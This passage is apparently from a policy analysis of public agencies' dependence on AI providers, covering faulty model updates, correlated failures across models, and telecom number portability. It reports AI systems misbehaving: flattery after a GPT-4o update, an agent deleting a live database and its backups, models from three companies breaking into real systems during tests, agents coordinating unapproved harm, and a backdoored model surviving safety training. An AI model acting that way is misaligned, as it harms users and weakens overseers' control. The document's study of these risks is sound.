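OpenAI had tried the faulty update on a small group of users first. This kind of *staged release* is meant to expose a fault while it affects few people. The group has to be large enough for the fault to appear. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000, it has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 500 conversations and a 99% chance in 5,000. Someone also has to recognise it as a fault. The flattery was probably easy to find in the test conversations, but the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company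 has since promised to test for it and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

### Shared instructions and filters

A provider can also change a model's behaviour without altering its weights. On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI updated the software that feeds posts from the social network X to its chatbot, Grok. The update accidentally restored old instructions to match the tone of other posts and not to fear giving offence. Grok began praising Hitler, sometimes unprompted. xAI disabled the chatbot on X after 16 hours, according to its statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

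xAI said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, as Wccftech reported. If so, a business that reached the model through the API with its own instructions would have escaped the fault. Even within the consumer product, the trouble centred on the public account, which xAI froze while leaving private chats open, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. But Elon Musk, xAI's founder, wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok through its instructions and had found "too much garbage" in the foundation model, according to Maginative (2025). Both statements could be true if the old instructions brought out a tendency that was already in the weights. API customers would then have had the tendency too, even if their own instructions never triggered it.

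A hidden instruction can affect business users through the tools they build with. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 to the software around its models. One change added an instruction to keep the text between actions to 25 words or fewer. Anthropic withdrew it after four days, having found that it lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. Another change contained a bug that kept erasing the model's record of its reasoning, so an agent could continue a task without a record of why it had started.

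The changes affected Claude Code, a programming tool, and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit other developers use to build agents, but not the API itself. An agency that had built an agent with the kit could therefore have been affected, while one calling the same model directly through the API would not have been. These faults made the model less capable and were not alignment failures, but an instruction that made the model conceal uncertainty could spread in the same way.

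Providers also place shared filters around their models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, because it feared someone might use Fable 5 to develop a biological weapon. As a result, users asking about their symptoms or lab results could get a weaker model's answer. Anthropic chose this policy deliberately, and users could see when it applied. On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower filter that reduced these diversions by about 85% in testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

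Another filter in Fable 5 was at first invisible to users. According to Fortune (2026), people using the model to build their own AI systems would get a less capable model instead. After researchers protested, Anthropic agreed to show users when this happened and to give API customers a reason. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company called the invisible filter "the wrong tradeoff". It had made the filter invisible because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a visible one takes longer to make robust.

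Attackers can probe a shared filter from an ordinary account and perfect a jailbreak there before using it on other services. If a deployer has its own filter, attackers have to start again on that deployer's service, where repeated attempts may attract attention.

### Pinned versions and forced retirement

A deployer can *pin* a model by requesting one fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind each version name never change. But the company can still change the safety filters, the method of choosing each word, and the software that directs requests to machines. If a pinned model starts behaving differently, Anthropic advises customers to suspect one of these changes.

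Anthropic's customers had this problem in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces it to three bugs, none of them in the model's weights. From 5 August, the company sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines set up for much longer documents, which gave worse answers. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic. Two more bugs appeared in late August. One inserted Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, and the other occasionally made the model miss the most likely next word. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* highlights Anthropic's notice that a faulty software upgrade had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, although the model's version number had not changed.

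All three bugs reached businesses through Anthropic's own API. Customers who bought the models through Amazon or Google avoided the two later bugs and most of the effects of the first, which sent requests to the wrong machines. On Amazon's Bedrock, where GOV.UK Chat runs, at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests were misdirected. At that rate, a service with 10,000 requests a day would have had about 18 misdirected, compared with 1,600 at the worst rate on Anthropic's API. A few users could still have received repeated bad answers, because follow-up questions tended to go to the same wrong machine. Anthropic fixed the misdirection on 4 September, but the fix didn't reach Google's cloud until 16 September and took longer to reach Amazon's.

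Pinning a model version gives much better protection against new weights, but only until the provider retires the old ones. Customers of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud can accept each new default version, upgrade only when their current version retires, or refuse automatic upgrades. If they refuse, their service stops working on the retirement date, according to Microsoft. Services set up with the default policy upgrade automatically, according to Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum.

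Microsoft promises government customers at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. The hypothetical agency with 30 workflows needed three weeks to revalidate just one of them. It could return to the old version if the new one was unsatisfactory, but only until the old one was retired. Notice of retirement can be longer, as when OpenAI gave about six months for several image models due to shut down on 1 December 2026.

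Model retirements can also move services pinned to different versions onto the same one. Suppose ten agencies use four different versions of a model, so a fault in one version affects only some of them. If the provider retires all four versions within a year and recommends the same successor, the ten agencies may end up on identical weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, so it could offer the models again, but it still withdraws them from customers.

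### Habits that pass to other models

A new model can also inherit habits from the one it replaces. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), for example, reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI eventually traced much of the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". A reward signal meant to encourage playful language had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or similar creatures.

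OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but the habit of mentioning goblins grew at nearly the same relative rate when it was off. The company then reused some of the models' answers as training examples, which reinforced the habit. It retired the personality in March 2026. It had already begun training GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the mentions.

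OpenAI's figures cover ChatGPT, and its account also mentions Codex. But the habit appeared even without the Nerdy instructions, so API customers probably got it too. An agency that fine-tuned GPT-5.5 would have started from the same weights. If it trained the model on 5,000 benefits letters, the model might have stopped mentioning goblins in letters but not in other kinds of writing. A tendency to agree with officials could persist in the same way if none of the agency's examples taught the model to disagree. The mixed results from Bommasani and colleagues suggest that how much survives depends on the training.

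### One update in three offices

Suppose a provider makes its model slightly more agreeable, and three public bodies receive the update on the same Monday.

A woman asks a benefits helpline whether it matters that her adult son has moved back in. She assumes it doesn't, since he is leaving in the summer. With its old model, the helpline would have asked about his income, but with the new one it tells her not to worry. Four months later the agency demands repayment and records that she failed to report a change in her household.

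At a hypothetical clinic, the model listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. A patient says that he has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets and feels much better. The old model would have listed this for follow-up, but the new one writes that he is managing well without medication. The doctor signs the note, so the clinic later treats the omission as the doctor's mistake. During the GPT-4o episode, one user posted a screenshot of a similar response, in which ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of them for coming off medication (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025).

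A planning officer asks the new model to summarise 60 objections to a block of flats, and mentions that she expects to approve the building. Two of the objectors are engineers who warn about drainage, but the model groups their letters with general complaints about building work. The council approves the flats, and when the street floods two winters later, residents blame the officer.

These mistakes surface at different times and in different complaints systems, and each can be blamed on a person. The offices may not know that the model changed. OpenAI, for example, did not announce its April 2025 update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle.

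Routine checks could miss the fault too. Suppose each office checks 200 cases a month, and the update raises the share with errors from 2% to 3%. Each office would then find about six errors a month instead of four. Because it would find six or more in about one month in five even without the update, it would have little reason to investigate. If 30 such offices pooled their checks, they would find about 180 errors instead of 120, and the chance of a total that high without a real change is less than one in a million. But the offices would have to count errors in a comparable way, and someone would have to add up the results.

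Human review is weaker against this fault than against most, because the planning officer is less likely to question a summary that supports what she already believed. A better check would be to give the model the same objections twice, once with a note that the officer favours approval and once with a note that she opposes it. If the summaries differ in substance, the model is adjusting them to fit her view. The deployer's instructions can also help. The helpline could require the model to ask about income whenever someone joins a household, which would have prevented the woman's debt.

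If the model works as an agent, it may cause harm before anyone reviews its actions. A helpline agent could close the woman's query, mark her household as unchanged and approve the next payment within seconds. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's live database and then its backups in April 2026. Nobody had attacked the agent, which was working on a routine task. The survey, published by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. A provider can restore an old model in a day, but that does not bring back a deleted database or cancel a payment.

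### One place to repair

Customers who share a provider also benefit from its repairs. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update for hundreds of millions of people in about a day, and none of them had to install anything. If 100 agencies each built their own model, each would need people who could find a fault, retrain the model and retest it. A large provider also has more customers to report faults, and it can stop a bad model before anyone uses it. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

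This is a good argument when people notice the fault. Grok's posts were public and grotesque, so xAI knew about them by the next morning. According to the providers' own accounts, other faults took longer to discover.

| Fault | Time to recognise it | Time from then to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's extremist posts | Overnight | Same day |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 3 days | 2 days |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | More than a week | About a week or less |
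| Claude's misdirected requests | 3 to 4 weeks | About a week, longer on other clouds |
| Goblins | Unknown | Incomplete after 5 months |

Suppose 100 services share a faulty model, and the provider can repair it two days after someone recognises the problem. If recognising it takes three days, the services spend a total of 500 service-days on the faulty model. If it takes 180 days, the total is 18,200. An instant repair would cut the first total by 40% but the second by only about 1%, because almost all the harm from a subtle fault comes before anyone starts on the repair.

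A single provider may also struggle to recognise such a fault, because it can study conversations but doesn't usually learn what happens afterwards, such as a claimant falling into debt or a street flooding. Its access to conversations may be limited too. Anthropic said its privacy rules made the 2025 bugs harder to investigate because engineers could not freely examine the affected conversations. The offices know more about outcomes, but each sees only its own. When a provider misjudges a warning, as OpenAI did when its testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o, the mistake affects every customer who receives the update.

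A second provider's model could help expose a fault that nobody has complained about. If the planning office gave the same 60 letters to the second model and got a summary that began with the drainage warning, the officer would have a reason to read the engineers' letters herself. The comparison wouldn't help if the second model had also learned to flatter her.

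## Whether models from different providers fail independently

Premise 4 is that services on different providers would fail more independently than services that share a provider. Engineers tested a similar idea on ordinary software in the 1980s.

### Programs written apart

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer most of them give. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail on the same run only about three times in a million.

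In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two American universities to each write the decision-making part of an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and was then run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

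As far as anyone could tell, the students had not copied from their classmates. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. In one of these faults, students checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, had already developed a theory of such coincidences. Its key idea, as Popov and Littlewood (2004) explain in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

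P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the value expected under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so even programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 95% of an agency's letters are easy and 5% are hard. Each of two models misreads 1% of the easy letters and 41% of the hard ones, or 3% overall. Both misread the same letter 0.85% of the time, more than nine times the 0.09% expected if their failures were independent. The correlation between their failures, the *r* of the variance formula, is about 0.26, even though the models have nothing in common except the letters. A second model can still be very useful despite this correlation, because when the first misreads a letter, the second reads it correctly 72% of the time.

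Popov and Littlewood also describe a later version of the theory that requires teams to use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. A language model and a keyword search for "eviction" probably miss different letters, so cheap conventional software might complement a model better than a second model would.

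### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding agents running 23 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini from 2025 and early 2026. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the first 200 tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed in the next million tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

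Much of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several agents' programs.

Using different agents made identical failures only slightly less common. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those written by the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those written by different agents. But none of the 11 programs by OpenAI's agent that passed the first tests ever failed, so a buyer who happened to pair one of them with a faulty program would have been completely protected.

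Ron and colleagues also let every possible group of three programs vote. Groups failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. This difference overstates the usual benefit of voting, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-program average is about 173. Still, 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader experiment, which tested programs from 12 models on 224 contest-style problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. Groups of three achieved 43%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure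 dropped below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt, so an agency should not expect much protection from asking one model the same question in two ways.

In these experiments, then, rival models shared somewhat fewer mistakes than copies of one model did, but many more than chance would produce.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Most of the other evidence comes from exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question,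 the figure was 42%, compared with 13% from guessing.

These percentages count only the questions that both models got wrong. They show that when both are wrong, comparing their answers will often fail to reveal it. An agency with a backup most needs to know how often both models get the same question wrong, which these percentages do not measure.

The provider's name was a poor predictor of similarity. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the second. Accuracy had a larger effect on the first leaderboard, where agreement rose by more than 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both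 got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

The same pattern makes models less reliable at checking other models. Kim and colleagues had each company's best model judge the rest, and found that it overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured similarity between models, adjusting for their accuracy, and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. It tested 2024 models, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and found that judges favoured models similar to themselves. A service such as GOV.UK Chat, where models both write and grade the answers, could therefore benefit from using another provider's model as the grader, but people should still grade a sample of the answers.

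Asking more models does not correct the errors they share. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) argues that crowds of people can be wise because their members have different experiences, while models trained on overlapping text often give the same plausible wrong answer. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore suggests treating unanimity on an ambiguous or novel case as a possible warning sign.

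Using different models can still reduce the number of people rejected by every employer. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who used models to rank applicants' CVs for the same job, each interviewing the top quarter. If all of them used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% got none, far more than the 0.3% expected if the employers' preferences were unrelated.

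### What counts as coincidence

The highest correlation in this literature comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three now-old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. An error was the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

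The comparison is weaker than it looks because both forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose 30% of events happen, and two people forecast by tossing separate coins, each saying 20% for heads and 60% for tails. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.84, since both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it does not. The models in Spiro's study did not forecast at random, and all three did tend to predict that events would happen. But a correlation of 0.8 does not by itself show that the models use similar reasoning, and the range for humans came from other research, which may have involved different questions.

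The examination studies have a related weakness, because Jo's finding came from the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, and Garg worked on both papers. Jo found that excess agreement between models can almost vanish under a different baseline. Once the baseline allowed for hard questions, some pairs of models even agreed slightly less than expected.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because Jo had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When he included only OpenAI's models, they no longer seemed correlated, because the method labelled whatever they all got wrong as hard. Their similarity reappeared as he added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right. The method can therefore miss similarity when all the models in the pool are alike, and Jo could not say whether this was true of the leaderboard models.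 He also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

An agency's remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If both models misread a letter because it is hard, a third provider's model will probably misread it too, and the agency should send such letters to a person. If they misread it because they were trained on the same text, a model or program built differently might read it correctly.

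### Sixty-seven models and a marking error

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined the worst case, in which every available model is wrong. Any system that picks one model's answer is then wrong too, however it chooses. The study tested 67 models from 21 providers in June 2026 and at first reported that all of them had failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That was more than twice the rate predicted from how often pairs of models failed together, which seemed to show that models across the industry shared a weakness.

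The correction published in September as *CO · FAILURE* (2026) reduced the number of questions that every model failed in one mathematics test from 17 to zero. An audit traced 16 of the 17 cases to faulty grading, such as a reference answer written in a form that no response could match, and the other to an answer cut off before the end. The study also found no question that every model failed in its other mathematics tests, its science test or its programming test. Every model failed one of 124 questions in a general-knowledge test, but reviewers judged that question ambiguous.

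This is the most favorable recent evidence for premise 4, because the models are current and come from many providers. But zero in 330 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. An agency will also have two or three providers, not 67 models, so all of its models may get a question wrong that one of the others would get right. The agency also has to know which model to believe. On the mathematics problems, the best single model was already right 98.8% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among all 67 could have added only 1.2 percentage points.

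The marking error also raises a doubt about the earlier studies. When an answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are both marked wrong and counted as agreeing. This would happen more often with more accurate models, so some of the similarity that Kim and colleagues found among strong models could come from mistakes in the test.

### Choosing models that fail differently

If knowing the provider doesn't help much in judging how similar two models are, a buyer needs another way to choose a second model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) propose a method that needs no answer key. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using ordinary file compression. Two texts built in similar ways take up less space when compressed together than two texts built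 differently. They then shuffled each text and compressed it again to subtract the effects of its length and mix of characters.

Pairs of models whose answers differed more in structure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of test questions. The average correlation was a modest −0.22 after controlling for the models' abilities and the meaning of their answers. Differences in meaning did not help predict shared errors after controlling for differences in structure. Groups of five models chosen for their variety gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

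A public body could use this to make a shortlist, since it costs little and needs no confidential cases. It should not replace a test on the body's own work, because a correlation of −0.22 leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained, and Tieman and Markou did not test models working as agents.

### From wrong answers to bad behaviour

Examination errors are mostly failures of knowledge or skill, whereas the planning office's model had the skill to report the drainage warning but had become too agreeable to do so. None of these studies measured whether rival models flatter, deceive or act recklessly in the same cases, so their figures are weak evidence of how often alignment failures coincide. The evidence on that question consists of research on shared causes and a few incidents.

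Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists what two AI systems may share even when separate organisations run them, including training data, a common ancestor model, training methods, and the surrounding tools and instructions. Changing vendor changes the training methods and perhaps the ancestry, but the training data will usually still overlap. Ghanem argues this from earlier research and does not measure it.

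Overlapping training data could give models the same hidden fault as well as similar opinions. Ghanem cites one study showing that an attacker can plant material in the large web datasets used for training at modest cost, and another in which a model trained to insert bugs when given a secret signal kept doing so after safety training. If several providers collected the same planted pages, their models could acquire the same hidden behaviour. Neither study shows this happening at two providers at once.

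Training methods could also make rival models more alike. Other providers have much the same users as OpenAI, so any that train on users' approval, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could end up with a flattering model. Spiro suggests that training on human feedback may have given models similar habits of judgment. Kim and colleagues cite research finding that different models' answers on creative tasks resembled one another much more than different people's did.

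In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Ghanem counts two models distilled from the same model as sharing ancestry, even if they come from different companies. A developer can also train on a rival's answers by accident, by collecting web pages that the rival's model generated. For example, a model trained on OpenAI's answers could have picked up the goblin habit. But if a provider stops its model from flattering users after a competitor has copied its answers, the competitor's model keeps the fault until its own developer notices.

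### Break-ins by three companies' models

In 2026, models from three companies broke into real computer systems during tests. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models did so during cybersecurity exercises. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

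Meta and Google confirmed similar events. CNN reported Meta's in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

An agency that had moved from Anthropic to Google to avoid this kind of recklessness might have gained nothing. All three companies train agents to finish difficult tasks, and a model that learns to persist may also learn to ignore signs that it should stop.

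But the incidents are weak evidence of how strongly such failures are correlated. The companies had asked their models to attack computer systems, which a benefits agency would not do. Similar mistakes in setting up the tests could explain the resemblance just as well as similar dispositions in the models. The timing may also be misleading, since one company's disclosure can prompt others to search their own records. Nobody has published how many comparable tests ended without a break-in, so there is no failure rate for any of the three, let alone a correlation between them.

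Another case from 2026 shows that copies of one system can fail together. Tieman and Markou describe an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. A group of different models might have included more that refused, but the break-ins at three companies are a reason not to assume so.

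### Different error rates on election questions

Rival products can also have very different error rates. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots questions about how to vote. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, 14% of October's answers were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

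If the chatbots answered the same questions, these rates limit how far their failures can overlap. Out of 100 questions, Claude would get about 33 wrong and ChatGPT about 10. Even if Claude missed all 10 of the questions ChatGPT missed, ChatGPT would be right on the other 23, so the correlation between their failures could not be above about 0.47. The rates don't rule out that much overlap, though, and if it occurred, Claude would be useless as a check on ChatGPT.

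The differences may come as much from the products as from the models. Copilot, which Microsoft originally built on OpenAI's models, did much worse than ChatGPT. A chatbot that searches an official website before answering will find a changed deadline, while one that relies on its training may give the old one. An agency can make that sort of improvement without changing provider. Most of these errors probably came from outdated information, so they are weak evidence about whether the chatbots would flatter or deceive in the same situations.

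### Where a second provider helps

Premise 4 is strongest for loss of access. One company's bankruptcy or broken server does not usually stop a rival's model, and the February order against Anthropic left OpenAI's and Google's models available to American agencies. A second provider does not help if both models run on the same cloud host and it goes down, or if one government restricts both companies. For example, a British ministry that uses two American providers has little protection against an American export rule.

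A second provider should also help protect against faulty updates. Providers retrain their models and change their models' instructions at different times, and GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's extremist posts and Claude's misdirected requests each began with a change at one company. A rival's model is likely to be unaffected during such an episode, unless its developer distilled it from the faulty one.

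It is less certain whether models from different providers fail independently when attacked. *Consensus is Not Verification* cites research finding that inputs designed to mislead one model often mislead others, because the models have learned similar features. A hidden instruction in a letter might therefore work on both providers' models, though the providers' filters may differ.

Using models from different providers is least certain to protect against persistent tendencies, such as agreeing with the user or finishing a task no matter what. Similar training data and rewards could produce these tendencies in every leading model at once, and there is no published correlation for how often this happens.

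An agency could measure this using a ratio that Ghanem proposes for pairs of systems. Suppose the planning office collects 100 summaries that its usual model has slanted towards the officer's opinion, and has staff write 100 more with the same slant. It then has a rival provider's model look for the slant. If the rival model misses 10 of the staff's summaries and 30 of the usual model's, the ratio is 3, meaning it is three times as likely to miss a slant when another model produced it. The rival model still catches 70 of the usual model's 100 slanted summaries. Whether that justifies the cost of a second provider depends on how much harm the other 30 would do, and on whether a person reading the original letters would have caught them.

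## Number portability and interconnection in telecoms

Premise 5 is that rules or fallbacks can reduce dependence at an acceptable cost, and telephone regulators have decades of experience with two such rules. *Number portability* lets customers keep their phone numbers when they change carrier. *Interconnection* obliges carriers to pass each other's calls, so that a customer of a small carrier can reach everyone on a large one. A country could have either rule without the other. Customers who moved to a small carrier would then have to give their friends a new number if there were no portability, or might be unable to call them if there were no interconnection.

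The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 mandated both number portability and interconnection. Under the U.S. Code's *Interconnection* section, every carrier must connect with other carriers, directly or indirectly, and local carriers must offer number portability as far as technically feasible. Companies that already ran local networks in 1996 must also connect rivals at a quality at least equal to what they provide for themselves, and give public notice of changes that would affect how the networks work together.

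The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 also requires a network operator to negotiate interconnection when another operator asks for it. Customers have a right to keep their numbers when they switch carriers. The new carrier leads the process, and the number must work within one working day of the agreed date.

### How a number moves

The three digits after 800 in an American toll-free number used to identify the long-distance carrier, so a business that changed carriers had to change the number printed on its catalogues and advertisements. On 1 May 1993, local networks began looking up each toll-free number's carrier in a database instead.

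Mobile and landline numbers are now transferred in much the same way. The customer applies to the new carrier, which sends a request to the old one. Once the old carrier has confirmed the account details, a central database records the change. When someone calls the number, the caller's network looks it up, finds a code for the new carrier's equipment and sends the call there. American carriers use their own copies of the database, so a failure of the central database would delay new transfers without stopping calls.

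The Code of Federal Regulations' *Porting Intervals* (2026) requires American carriers to transfer a landline number within one business day in simple cases. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, set this limit in *Local Number Portability Porting Interval and Validation Requirements* (2009). The previous limit was four days, and mobile carriers were already working to a 2.5-hour standard, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC reduces phone number porting interval to one business day* (2009). The firm noted that a shorter wait gives the old carrier less chance to interfere.

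### Lower prices

The clearest evidence on prices comes from the toll-free reform. In *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, Viard studied 219 new and revised AT&T contracts for large businesses from 1990 to 1994. Some included no toll-free service, so portability should not have affected their prices. After portability, call prices fell by 4.4% on average but did not change significantly on the contracts without toll-free service. Because toll-free calls made up about 31% of the average contract, Viard estimated that toll-free prices fell by about 14%.

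AT&T could not charge existing customers more than new ones, so its case is similar to that of AI providers with a single price list. Viard had to use the phone lines covered by each contract to estimate its mix of calls, and had no comprehensive data on how many customers switched.

American mobile carriers had to offer number portability from 24 November 2003. Park (2011), in *The economic impact of wireless number portability*, found that monthly prices fell by $0.19 (0.97%) for plans with the fewest minutes, $3.64 (4.84%) for medium plans and $10.29 (6.81%) for the largest. In an earlier version of the paper, Park suggested that carriers had been charging more to groups with high switching costs. Viard also found larger price cuts on larger contracts.

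Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, used similar data and estimated an average price fall of 5.4%. The estimate dropped to 2.1% when they left out the months at the beginning and end of the period. Both studies used advertised prices, which may differ from what customers paid. Portability began in every city at once, leaving no city without it for comparison, so another nationwide change that winter could explain part of the fall.

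Studies elsewhere found price cuts of a similar size. *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* (Cho, Ferreira and Telang, 2013) estimated that portability lowered prices by at least 4.15% across 15 EU countries. *Switching Costs and Introductory Pricing in the Wireless Service Industry* used customers' bills from Chile and found that the average price fell by 7.2% after a 2012 reform. That reform also let customers leave without contract restrictions, so the figure does not isolate the effect of portability.

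### More switching, if the transfer is quick

Portability achieves little if the transfer takes weeks. Research cited in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (Lyons, 2006) found that when British mobile carriers took an average of 25 days to move a number, only 12% of the residential customers who switched kept theirs. When the average fell to five days, the share rose to about 18% among residential customers and from half to about 80% among businesses.

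Lyons compared up to 38 countries between 1999 and 2004, grouping those with number portability by their time limit for transferring a number. Where the limit was five days or less, *churn* (the rate at which customers leave a network) rose by 13.6% in the short run, and prices fell by 6.6%. Where carriers could take longer, neither changed significantly.

The evidence for a five-day threshold is weaker than this contrast suggests. Lyons could not rule out that prices had fallen equally in the fast and slow countries. He also let the effect vary with the time limit, and estimated that a two-hour limit reduced prices by about 8% but a five-day limit by only 0.14%. His later paper, *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices* (2010), used data up to early 2006 and did find a significant difference between fast and slow countries. Prices in the fast countries fell by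 7.7% to 9.0% after about a year.

Neither paper could account for the fees some carriers charged to move a number, and both used official time limits for transfers because few countries published actual times. Churn is also an imperfect measure of switching because it includes people who give up their phones altogether.

More switching does not always bring lower prices. Lyons describes a 2005 study by Kim which estimated that portability reduced switching costs in South Korea by more than 35%. More customers switched, but prices kept falling at about 7% a year, with no obvious change when portability began.

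### Large networks did not always shrink

Hong Kong introduced mobile number portability in March 1999. RCR Wireless reported in *MNP Carrier-Switching Less Than Expected* that 88,116 customers switched in the first month, fewer than the industry had expected. In *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs*, Shi, Chiang and Rhee (2006) concluded that portability lowered prices but may have sped up concentration. Carriers charged less for calls between their own customers, so a large network offered more cheap calls than a small one. Once people could keep their numbers, more of them had reason to join the large network. This evidence comes from one city, where other changes in the market could have had the same effect.

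Wei and Zhu (2018), in *The Asymmetric Impact of Customer Information Portability on Service Competition*, found the opposite across 218 carriers in 52 countries, with small carriers gaining market share relative to large ones. But the large carriers generally stayed dominant and kept the more valuable contract customers, while small carriers tended to attract pay-as-you-go customers.

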